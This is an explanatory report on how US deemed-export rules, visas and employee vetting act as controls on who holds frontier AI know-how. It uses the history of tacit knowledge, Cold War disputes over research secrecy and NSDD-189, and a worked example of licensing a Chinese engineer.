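# Immigration and deemed-export rules as controls on who holds frontier AI know-how

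## How technical knowledge travels with people, and the rules that restrict it

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical information may go to another country. Most of them concern shipments, but a foreign engineer can learn how to make a controlled product without anything being shipped. US law therefore treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Immigration rules can have a similar effect, since refusing an engineer a visa also keeps them out of the laboratory. Governments can also restrict the spread of knowledge through security checks on staff and limits on where experts may go next.

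Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building them) is a difficult case for such rules. A few companies hold most of the know-how, and they hire worldwide. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Whether controls on people could work in this field depends first on what know-how a laboratory has and how it gets out.

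### The parts of frontier AI know-how

| Part | How it usually moves | Can a departing employee carry it in memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas: papers and public code | Anyone can read them | Yes, but a rival has them already |
| Source code: the programs that train and run models | A copied file, a glimpse of a screen | The crucial lines, yes; the whole codebase, no |
| Model weights: the numbers a model learns in training, enough to run it | A copied file | No |
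| Training data and recipes: the material, its proportions, the settings and order of training | Files for the data; documents or talk for the recipe | The data, no; much of the recipe, yes |
| Records of failed experiments | Files, memos, conversation | The conclusions, yes; the logs, no |
| Tacit knowledge: skill that documents do not fully capture | Working side by side, changing jobs | Yes, and people are the main place it exists |

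Weights are the easiest of the secret parts to guard, because they run to billions of numbers, which nobody memorises, and a company can keep them on a few secured servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, contrasts them with "algorithmic insights", the methods and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These sit in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a researcher who brought a rival eight months' worth of methods it lacked would help it about as much as doubling its computers.

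Some of these methods are very short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. A negative result can be even shorter. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, give the example of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Scaling it up on long, multi-step tasks was not enough for massive gains, and they think OpenAI's staff knew this well before outsiders did. A rival who hears about such a result can skip many expensive experiments.

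The same essay also gives a reason to doubt that there is much to protect. Buck and Anders think the companies have little "secret sauce", because models whose weights anyone can download are not far behind the closed ones, despite less computing power and worse data. Their median guess is that joining a frontier company would tell Buck about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But that guess covers only information useful for safety work, and Buck already hears plenty of industry gossip. It leaves out the practical ability to run a large training project, which a foreign laboratory trying to catch up might want most. They also note that the open models probably learned in part from the outputs of other models, so the gap in methods may be wider than the gap in performance.

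### Why documents are often not enough

In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), he and Graham Spinardi define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put fully into words, and that perhaps nobody can. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone could write instructions for.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study of how technical knowledge travels. It concerns the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970 after it had been classified for two years. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and then at the North American laboratories they had learned from. The simple version was not a big project, and someone who had built one before could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody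 who had succeeded from written sources alone, even with internal reports. The laboratories learned from others that already had the skill, through visits and phone calls or by taking on their staff. Four of the twelve links he traced were long-term moves of staff.

The missing knowledge was often a mundane detail. In a later Q&A with *Physics Today*, Collins explained that anyone working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser would not work. Visitors to a successful laboratory had seen the capacitor mounted on a frame close to the electrode and did the same. Even experts could be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed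 very precise machining. A group that tried this found it impossible, while an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail and had no trouble.

Part of what Collins saw was secrecy. Scientists told him that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory remarked that an article never contains enough for someone else to repeat the work. The difference between secrecy and tacit knowledge matters for designing controls, because a spy can steal information that colleagues withhold but has no file to steal when nobody has written the knowledge down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes Russian measurements of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

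Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because states had strong reasons to hurry and sometimes had the plans. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. They acknowledge that having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war explains much of that time, so missing skill explains only part of the delay. The British case counts slightly against the idea that people are all a programme needs. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain's attempt to copy it also took longer than the Manhattan Project. A few returning experts evidently carry only a fraction of what the thousands of people on a project know.

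Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, compares two American weapons laboratories. When the United States set up its second, at Livermore in 1952, the designers had access to all the explicit knowledge from the first, at Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying out novel designs and materials, so a lack of tacit knowledge may not be the only reason. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but that the lack is unlikely to stop it. The advantage of having tacit knowledge also shrinks as skill gets built into equipment. PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and now laboratories buy a machine. If AI is similar, controls on people can delay other programmes,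 but the delay will get shorter as know-how gets built into public software.

The evidence on AI itself is thinner. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) traces nearly every significant frontier model back through a small, dense network of people, with Google Brain as the main source of OpenAI's talent and OpenAI as the common ancestor of much of the rest. Amodei followed this path from Google Brain to OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then founded Anthropic with a group of OpenAI colleagues. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) draws on older research in other industries, which found that firms gain know-how by hiring engineers from knowledgeable competitors. This evidence makes it likely that capability moves with people in AI too, but it doesn't show how much of a new company's capability comes from what its founders remembered,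 rather than from their talent or the money they could raise.

### What counts as an export, and who counts as foreign

Two sets of US rules apply to this kind of movement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and related technical data.

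The EAR's definition of a deemed export, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), covers "technology" and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that machines run. Under the Bureau's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release includes letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, and any spoken or written exchange of it, so a whiteboard session can be an export. Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, a compliance glossary from a US national laboratory, gives lab notes, unpublished "know-how" and participation in meetings as examples. The rule therefore reaches tacit knowledge, at least when somebody shows or explains it. The fundamental research exclusion exempts research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, according to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

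A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* make clear that students, scholars and researchers outside those groups are all subject to the rule. A deemed export needs a foreign destination, which the recipient's nationality supplies. The law counts a permanent resident as a US person, so a release to one has no foreign destination. A Chinese citizen who might need a licence to read a controlled file would therefore no longer need one once she got her green card, even though her nationality and personal ties had not changed.

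The EAR and the ITAR determine a foreign person's nationality differently. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Under the ITAR, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explain, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence. If an engineer was born a Chinese citizen and is now a Canadian one, showing him controlled technology is an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and China under the ITAR. That can decide whether he gets the work, since the State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, as Just Security notes. Where someone's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

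### Who controls what, over one career

The Commerce and State Departments decide on export licences. State also issues visas, while the Department of Homeland Security admits people at the border and decides on work status and green cards. Employers do most of the vetting, often under a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access controlled technology and under what safeguards. Security agencies can help, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed personnel vetting among the kinds of assistance they might offer AI companies.

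Limits on departure are more piecemeal. Employers rely on confidentiality agreements and trade secret law. BIS's "US persons rule" restricts what US citizens, residents and firms may do to support certain foreign activities, such as advanced chipmaking in China. At the strictest security levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a laboratory would also restrict its researchers' travel.

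In the history of nuclear weapons, the arrival of foreign scientists for training seems to have mattered at least as much as the departure of experts. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States funded work for its weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills to hostile states. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that the feared exodus to such states never happened. Countries that built successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners. They sent their own scientists abroad to train and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

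When a Chinese student applies for a doctorate in machine learning at an American university, the visa is the control that matters. Once she arrives, her research needs no export licence as long as it is fundamental research that her group intends to publish.

When a frontier laboratory hires a Chinese national after she graduates, she needs permission to work from Homeland Security. If the job involves technology or source code that the EAR restrict for China, her employer also needs a deemed-export licence before she sees it. The employer does its own vetting too. For part of June 2026, Commerce went further and required a licence for any foreign person's access to two Anthropic models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. If she later gets a green card, the deemed-export rule no longer applies to her, and what she can see depends on her employer's internal limits.

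Then a company in China offers her a job. None of the rules that governed her arrival stops her from leaving. Carrying controlled files out would be an ordinary export, and so would explaining controlled technology to her new colleagues, because a conversation abroad is also a release. While she remains a permanent resident, the US persons rule still applies to her for the activities it covers. It would not have applied if she had gone home while on a work visa. Her confidentiality agreement still protects particular secrets. But as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out, such contracts do not stop tacit expertise from spreading when researchers change jobs, and trade secret law does not cover an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, which may be the main reason the company wants her.

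## Deciding which knowledge to restrict, from the atomic bomb to the end of the Cold War

An official who wants to keep sensitive knowledge from foreigners must first decide which knowledge is sensitive. An employer needs a deemed-export licence only for technology that the government has chosen to control, and a security check does little good if nobody has decided what the employee must not see. What the United States chose to restrict changed greatly during the Cold War. In 1946 Congress made almost all knowledge of atomic energy secret. Around 1980 officials tried to apply export rules to conference talks and university laboratories, and in 1985 President Reagan told them to leave most of that research unrestricted.

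### Atomic energy, secret from the start

Physicists themselves were the first to try to restrict knowledge of nuclear fission. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began asking colleagues in February 1939 to withhold their fission results. Some refused, and a government committee showed no interest in imposing controls. By June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit was running a review in which a committee read fission papers before publication and held back the sensitive ones. These would eventually appear under their original dates so that their authors got the credit.

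One of the papers that physicists withheld showed that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist says only that the German programme might have gone differently with the American result. Still, this is about the best case for secrecy in this history, because the useful knowledge was a single measurement, few people had it, and a few years' silence was enough.

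Congress was less selective after the war. Senator McMahon's first draft of an atomic energy law would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and in early 1946 news of Soviet atomic spying made them more inclined to restrict everything. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using it for power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish.

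Under ordinary classification, an official has to decide that a piece of information is secret. Quist explains that restricted data are "born classified", meaning the law covers them from the moment somebody has the idea, and officials can only decide whether to release them. The government doesn't have to own the information. A physicist working at home, with no clearance and no government money, could in principle produce restricted data that she had no right to publish.

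The Act also controlled who could see restricted data. Contractors and licensees could not give anyone access until the FBI had investigated that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had found that this would not endanger security. Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty.

### The Progressive case

A 1954 law replaced the Act but kept the rule, and in 1979 the government tried to enforce it against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued.

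The magazine's main defence was that any diligent reader could find the same facts in public sources. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, District Judge Warren (1979) accepted this for some of the article but concluded that it also contained concepts vital to the bomb's operation that he could not find in public sources. He also noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test. Building one from the article would still require a large industry and a skilled team, but he thought the article could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who had left part of the chain reaction out of an equation, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

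Warren then reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly silenced the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that resulted from wrongly letting it publish. On 26 March 1979 he granted a preliminary injunction, which was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind against an American publication.

The injunction against *The Progressive* did not keep the information secret. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a June 1979 recording from Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written his own article on thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. The court order forbade Knoll to say whether that article was accurate. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, other newspapers then published the secret information, the government gave up, and Morland's article appeared in November.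 No appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional.

Warren was probably right that a general description can save a foreign programme a lot of time. The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory's records of failed experiments. But the physicists of 1940 withheld a new result that only a few people knew, whereas the government in 1979 was trying to protect decades-old ideas, with enough clues in print for outsiders to try to reconstruct them.

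### Conference talks, visitors and microchips

By the mid-1970s, officials worried less about bombs than about technology with both civilian and military uses, above all microelectronics. Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, traces the change to a Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments. The task force recommended that export controls focus on design and manufacturing know-how, since a country that learned how to make a product would no longer need to buy it. In 1979 Congress ordered a list of militarily critical technologies based on this principle, and the Defense Department produced a classified document of many hundreds of pages.

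The first scientific meeting affected by the new approach was a 1980 conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data in tiny magnetised spots. Five days before it opened, according to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*, the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that talking to foreigners about technical data was an export. Speakers and organisers who ignored this risked up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland, China and the Soviet Union, and made other foreigners promise not to "re-export" what they heard. Physics Today reported in 1981 that another of the society's meetings went ahead because it was one of the few with published proceedings. The government was therefore treating technical details as an export when they were only spoken, even though the same details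 could be shared freely if they were going to be published.

Universities had similar trouble with visitors. In December 1981 the State Department asked four of them to restrict a visit by N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert. It wanted him to see only theoretical work, and no production research or anything funded by the Defense Department, even if unclassified. Stanford answered that it could not receive him on those terms. The following May, officers in New York detained Chinese graduate students who were about to fly home and searched them and their luggage, apparently without finding anything sensitive.

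The dispute over microchips was the most fundamental because it concerned who could do the research. In December 1980 the director of the Pentagon's programme for very fast integrated circuits suggested that only US citizens and immigrants should work on the projects it supported. He also raised the possibility of applying the EAR and the ITAR to unclassified results. The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify all of it. They wrote that this would defeat its own purpose, because most university scientists would change fields rather than work under such rules.

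In August 1982 the Defense Department went further and blocked papers at an optics conference in San Diego a few days before it began. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Most of those withdrawn were by government employees or reported work the department had funded, so its funding officers could have reviewed them months earlier.

### What the Corson panel found

The National Academy of Sciences had by then set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to find out how much American science was leaking. The CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency briefed the panel in secret. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of militarily useful American technology, but concluded that very little of it had come from universities and open science.

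According to intelligence officials, Soviet and East European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union had acquired. Most of the rest came through legal purchases and publications, and only "a small percentage" came through scientists and students. The National Academies panel found no documented case in which open scientific communication had caused a serious loss.

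That evidence was weaker than it sounds. The 70 percent is the share of the technology collected by intelligence services, which used open sources as well as theft. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) reports that American agencies had given priority to the larger leaks and had not looked specifically at open communication, except where it involved visitors from Communist countries. To prove a loss of this kind, an analyst would have had to trace information from an American laboratory to a particular Soviet weapon. So the panel could be fairly confident that the worst known losses came by other routes, but it could not say how much universities leaked in total.

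The agencies' record on visitors also suggests that the problem was small. A committee that screened exchange programmes formally reviewed about 7 percent of them and judged about a third of those, or roughly one programme in forty overall, to pose significant risks. Some of the warning signs were weak. Intelligence officers had counted long hours in the library as suspicious, and the subpanel remarked that this standard would make most American researchers suspects on their own campuses.

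The panel did worry about long-term visitors who worked on a project. A chip laboratory's most valuable knowledge was what the National Academies report called the "recipe", the practical steps for turning scientific principles into a product that a factory can make. The panel thought that people rarely pass on such know-how in writing or in a short conversation, and that visitors had to learn it by working alongside those who had it. Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left California for China in 1955, had learned his trade this way. AI know-how may be harder to protect, since some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain in a single conversation.

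The panel recommended leaving all university research unrestricted, basic or applied, unless the technology met every one of four criteria:

1. It is developing rapidly, and basic science soon turns into applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves techniques of process or production.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
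4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any friendly country that could also supply it has equally secure controls.

If government-supported research would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, the panel wanted officials to consider classifying it. For the few remaining cases that met all four criteria, it proposed written agreements. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from working directly on a project it funded, but not from the campus or the classroom. It could ask to see a manuscript and would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use the EAR or the ITAR for these grey areas.

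### Whether openness helped the adversary more

Reagan's officials had made the opposite case earlier in 1982, before the panel reported. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, argued that scientific exchanges were mostly one-sided and that the Soviet Union used them to gather technical information for its military. Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and said the weaknesses it exploited included universities' dislike of regulation. According to the National Academies report, people in government believed that the American lead was shrinking, that the Soviet Union could not have caught up as much as it had without Western technology, and that university research was moving closer to military uses. The panel agreed that more science was flowing to the Soviet Union than from it.

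In November 1983 the FBI arrested Alfred Zehe, an East German physicist, at another American Vacuum Society meeting. The charges concerned classified Navy documents from a man secretly working with the FBI, so the case was not the missing example it had seemed to be. The society's president told Physics Today that nobody was presenting classified information at the meeting. The panel had already listed espionage, equipment purchases and illegal trade among the channels that caused more serious losses than open science did.

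The panel replied to the officials that openness had done more for the United States than for its adversary. Its main example was the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s, which greatly boosted the electronics and computer industries and led, in the panel's view, to American superiority in both. The panel argued that restrictions would slow the country's own research and drive good people out of the fields that mattered most to the military. It called its alternative "security by accomplishment".

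Nobody had measured the gains on either side. After the Second World War the government released MIT's research on microwave radar, and Wallerstein judges that this enormously benefited universities and industry in the United States and abroad, including in the Soviet Union. Who benefits more depends on who can use a published result faster. In 1982 that was clearly the United States, because Soviet weapons designers were conservative and secrecy kept them apart from their own country's scientists. China has a large commercial AI industry that can use new papers quickly, so the panel's reply is weaker for AI today than it was for Soviet electronics.

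The government still wants both to protect research from foreign theft and to attract and retain the best foreign talent in critical fields. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) promises both, and Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) highlights the promise on talent.

### NSDD-189 and the research exclusions

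Reagan mostly sided with the universities. In September 1985 he signed the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually known as National Security Decision Directive 189 or NSDD-189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies or governments ordinarily restrict.

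The directive makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. An agency must decide whether to classify a project before it awards the money, so the university learns the project's status in advance, but the agency must also review its grants periodically and can classify the work later. If it doesn't classify the work, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it. This was simpler than the Corson panel's proposal because it left no middle category between classified and unrestricted research.

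The directive made an exception, however, for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export controls rest on statutes, so the directive alone did not rule out another dispute like the one over bubble memory. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned at the time that the policy contained a loophole. Researchers therefore depend on exclusions in the export rules themselves.

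The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published technology that the public can get and pass on freely. They also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose this second exclusion if they accept limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information. The exclusion covers the results of the research but not the controlled technology used to produce them. If a chipmaker lends a university group its controlled process data, a Chinese student can discuss the group's findings freely but may need a licence to see the data.

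The Defense Department later reaffirmed NSDD-189 in a memorandum, which the Association of American Universities reproduces in *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. Oddly, the fundamental research exclusion depends on the intention to publish rather than on how dangerous the result is. An AI company can claim the exclusion for methods it shares openly, but if it keeps the same methods secret, the government can require a licence before foreign staff see them.

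### Corson's criteria applied to AI

The four criteria are still useful for judging what is worth restricting. The comparison below applies them to three cases, with China in place of the Soviet Union: a published model architecture such as the transformer (the design behind most language models), a training recipe that one American company keeps secret, and the weights of that company's best model.

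| Criterion | Published architecture | Secret training recipe | Secret model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develops and spreads into use quickly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direct military use, or dual-use production technique | Doubtful | Yes | Depends on the model |
| Significant near-term military benefit | No | Possibly | Yes, if the model is well ahead of China's |
| No other source without equally secure controls | No | Until somebody else finds it | Until somebody else matches the model |

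All three items easily meet the first criterion. Algorithms have been improving very fast, according to the RAND report's estimate, and companies soon put new methods into products.

The second criterion is harder to apply. The White House strategy makes AI and autonomy one of three priorities for battlefield dominance, but that priority covers the whole field, while the panel's criteria apply to a particular technology. An architecture is a general design, close to the scientific concepts that the panel thought were of little practical use without a recipe. A training recipe is a production technique in almost exactly the panel's sense. Weights are a finished product, so they qualify only if the model has a direct military use, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

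On the third criterion, China gains nothing from a secret copy of an architecture it can already read about. A recipe could save its laboratories months of experiments, but only if they have the chips, data and skilled staff to use it. Using the weights takes much less. A military with suitable computers could run the model almost at once, without the slow absorption that held back the Soviet Union. The gain would depend on how good its own models already are. If Buck and Anders are right that freely downloadable models are not far behind the secret ones, the benefit may be small and will not last long.

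The fourth criterion rules out any restriction on the architecture. The recipe meets the criterion until a foreign laboratory finds an equivalent, which American officials may not notice because companies no longer publish their recipes. Only one company has the exact weights, but an adversary wants the capability, which a foreign model of the same quality would also provide.

So there is no case for restricting the architecture. There is a reasonable case for restricting the recipe, and a stronger one for restricting the weights of a model with clear military uses, but both hold only while the United States leads. Executives similarly told Corson's panel that they wanted the government to lift controls on a technology in their industries promptly once it was no longer state of the art.

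The tools from this period fit AI badly, though. Corson's written agreements and NSDD-189 both work through government funding, and frontier AI companies mostly raise their money privately. Ordinary classification applies to information that the government owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act covers private ideas, but only nuclear ones, and a version for AI would run into McMahon's difficulty, because much of the same code and mathematics can be used for both a chatbot and a weapon. That leaves export controls, which the Commerce Department used for its 2025 rule on model weights. They apply to a company's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad.

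## Getting a licence for a foreign employee

An employer has to work out for itself whether a foreign employee needs a deemed-export licence. Suppose a Californian chip company hires Lin, a Chinese citizen who has just finished a doctorate in the United States, on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers. Her team designs fast analogue-to-digital converters, which turn radio and radar signals into numbers a computer can process. If the team designed advanced AI chips instead, the company might not need a licence, because of a 2022 exemption described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

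### Whether the company needs a licence

The company first checks whether its technology is on the Commerce Control List, the part of the EAR that gives each controlled item a classification number. The fastest converters are listed because of their military uses, and a separate entry, 3E001, covers the technology for developing or producing them. That entry covers only the know-how specifically responsible for the controlled performance. Without a licence, Lin could learn how the company runs routine circuit simulations but not the design trick that pushes its converter past the list's speed limit, though in practice the same design file may contain both.

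Most companies classify their own technology. A company that is unsure can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), but getting an answer may take longer than getting a licence. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, classification requests took 201 days on average that year, and licence applications took 38.

The company then checks the exclusions. The fundamental research exclusion would have covered Lin's results if she had stayed at her university, but it doesn't cover a company's unpublished designs.

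A separate rule covers equipment, and it has confused even the officials who apply it. Lin may need to run a controlled test machine, and the EAR restrict "use" technology as well as know-how for development and production. GAO's *Export Controls* (2011), a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, explains how Commerce interprets "use". An employer releases "use" technology only if it passes on the information needed for all six activities: installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the machine. So the company doesn't need a licence just to teach Lin to operate the machine. The rule is meant to let foreign researchers work with equipment without learning enough to copy it.

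Lin has no green card and is not a refugee, so she is a foreign person, and the company must next determine which country sharing the technology with her counts as an export to. The table shows how the answer would change with her citizenship and residency history under the Bureau of Industry and Security's "most recent" test and under the broader ITAR test, which would apply if the team designed a chip specially for a missile.

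| Lin's position | Country that counts under the EAR | Countries that count under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | China | China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada | China and Canada |
| Former Chinese citizen, now a Canadian citizen | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None | None |

For Lin the relevant country is China, and sending this technology there requires a licence. The last step is to check for a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces an individual licence. One exception, called TSR, lets employers release some technology controlled for national security reasons to nationals of friendly countries, if the employee first promises in writing not to pass it on. Chinese citizens don't qualify, though an Indian colleague of Lin's could. Another exception, CIV, allowed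 some releases to Chinese nationals for civilian purposes until BIS abolished it in 2020.

The company should do all this before it petitions for Lin's visa. On the petition, Form I-129, the employer must certify either that she needs no export licence or that it will keep the technology from her until it has one. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) warns employers not to treat this certification as a routine checkbox, because it puts their export analysis on record with the government. Violating the EAR can bring a civil fine of roughly $374,000 or more, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

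### The application and its reviewers

The application looks much like one for shipping goods abroad. The company names the technology and its classification number, the destination (China), the end user (Lin) and what she will do with it. It also submits her résumé, her visa type and a list of her publications. One application can cover several people, but someone whose work spans different technologies may need more than one licence.

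*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sets out the timetable. BIS has nine calendar days for a first review. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. BIS must settle the case or refer it to the President within 90 days of receiving the application, although this count pauses in a few situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

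The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review licence applications. When GAO described the process in 2011, Defense looked at technical and intelligence concerns and could ask the Defense Intelligence Agency about applicants from certain countries. State considered whether the technology might help spread weapons. Energy reviewed the nuclear cases with advice from its national laboratories, and the FBI checked its records when Commerce asked.

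If the departments disagree about Lin, the case goes to an interagency Operating Committee and then, if necessary, to a more senior panel. Escalation is rare. In fiscal 2023 the committee reviewed 614 cases out of almost 38,000 applications, and 45 went on to the senior panel.

Until the licence arrives, the company can't release the controlled technology to Lin. She can work in the same building as the controlled designs, but she can't open the restricted files or sit in on a design review where colleagues explain the converter's critical circuit. A new engineer learns most of the job in design reviews, so the company may be paying her for months to do other work.

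### How long it takes

BIS reports average processing times for all export licences together, so the figures below are not specific to deemed exports. The average was 23 days in fiscal 2020 and 26 in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*. It was 38 days in 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed about 30,500 applications. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* calls the 2025 average expeditious, since it is well inside the 90-day limit and a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work.

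Lin's company should expect a longer wait than average. Shepardson reported for Reuters that applications involving China took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications. In early 2026 CSIS surveyed 31 technology exporters, mostly large semiconductor firms. More than half said their licences took over 180 days on average, and a third said over 300. Respondents complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports.

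The survey went out through trade associations that want faster licensing, and firms with bad experiences were more likely to answer, as CSIS acknowledges. But BIS's own average probably understates the problem, because it covers only applications that BIS has closed. Several firms told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage while its leaders decided on policy. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely, and noted that it had processed 20 percent fewer applications in 2025 than the average for 2019 to 2023.

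Staffing is one likely cause. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the part of BIS that handles licences had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, even though new controls on Russia and China added a lot of work. According to Warren's letter, the Commerce Department has since lost about a fifth of its staff.

The delays affect hiring. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35 percent of companies cited delays in deemed-export licences. Some reported what they considered unjustified rejections, difficulty recruiting foreign nationals, and understaffed research projects. The companies do business with China and want easier licensing, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

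### How many people get licences

Deemed exports are a small part of the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It processed 942 applications for them in 2021, out of the tens of thousands it handles each year. They have been a much larger share of licences for China, at least at times. In fiscal 2002, they made up 40 percent of the 777 licences BIS approved for China.

The most detailed public breakdown is GAO's for fiscal years 2004 to 2009. Commerce approved licences covering nearly 4,000 foreign nationals in that period, 55 percent of them from "Country A" and 11 percent from "Country B". GAO doesn't name the countries, but they are almost certainly China and India respectively. It reports about 149,000 skilled-worker visas for Country A and 818,000 for Country B, and Indians receive by far the most H-1B visas, followed by Chinese citizens. Computers, electronics, telecommunications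 and information security accounted for 83 percent of the technologies licensed, so Lin would have been a typical case.

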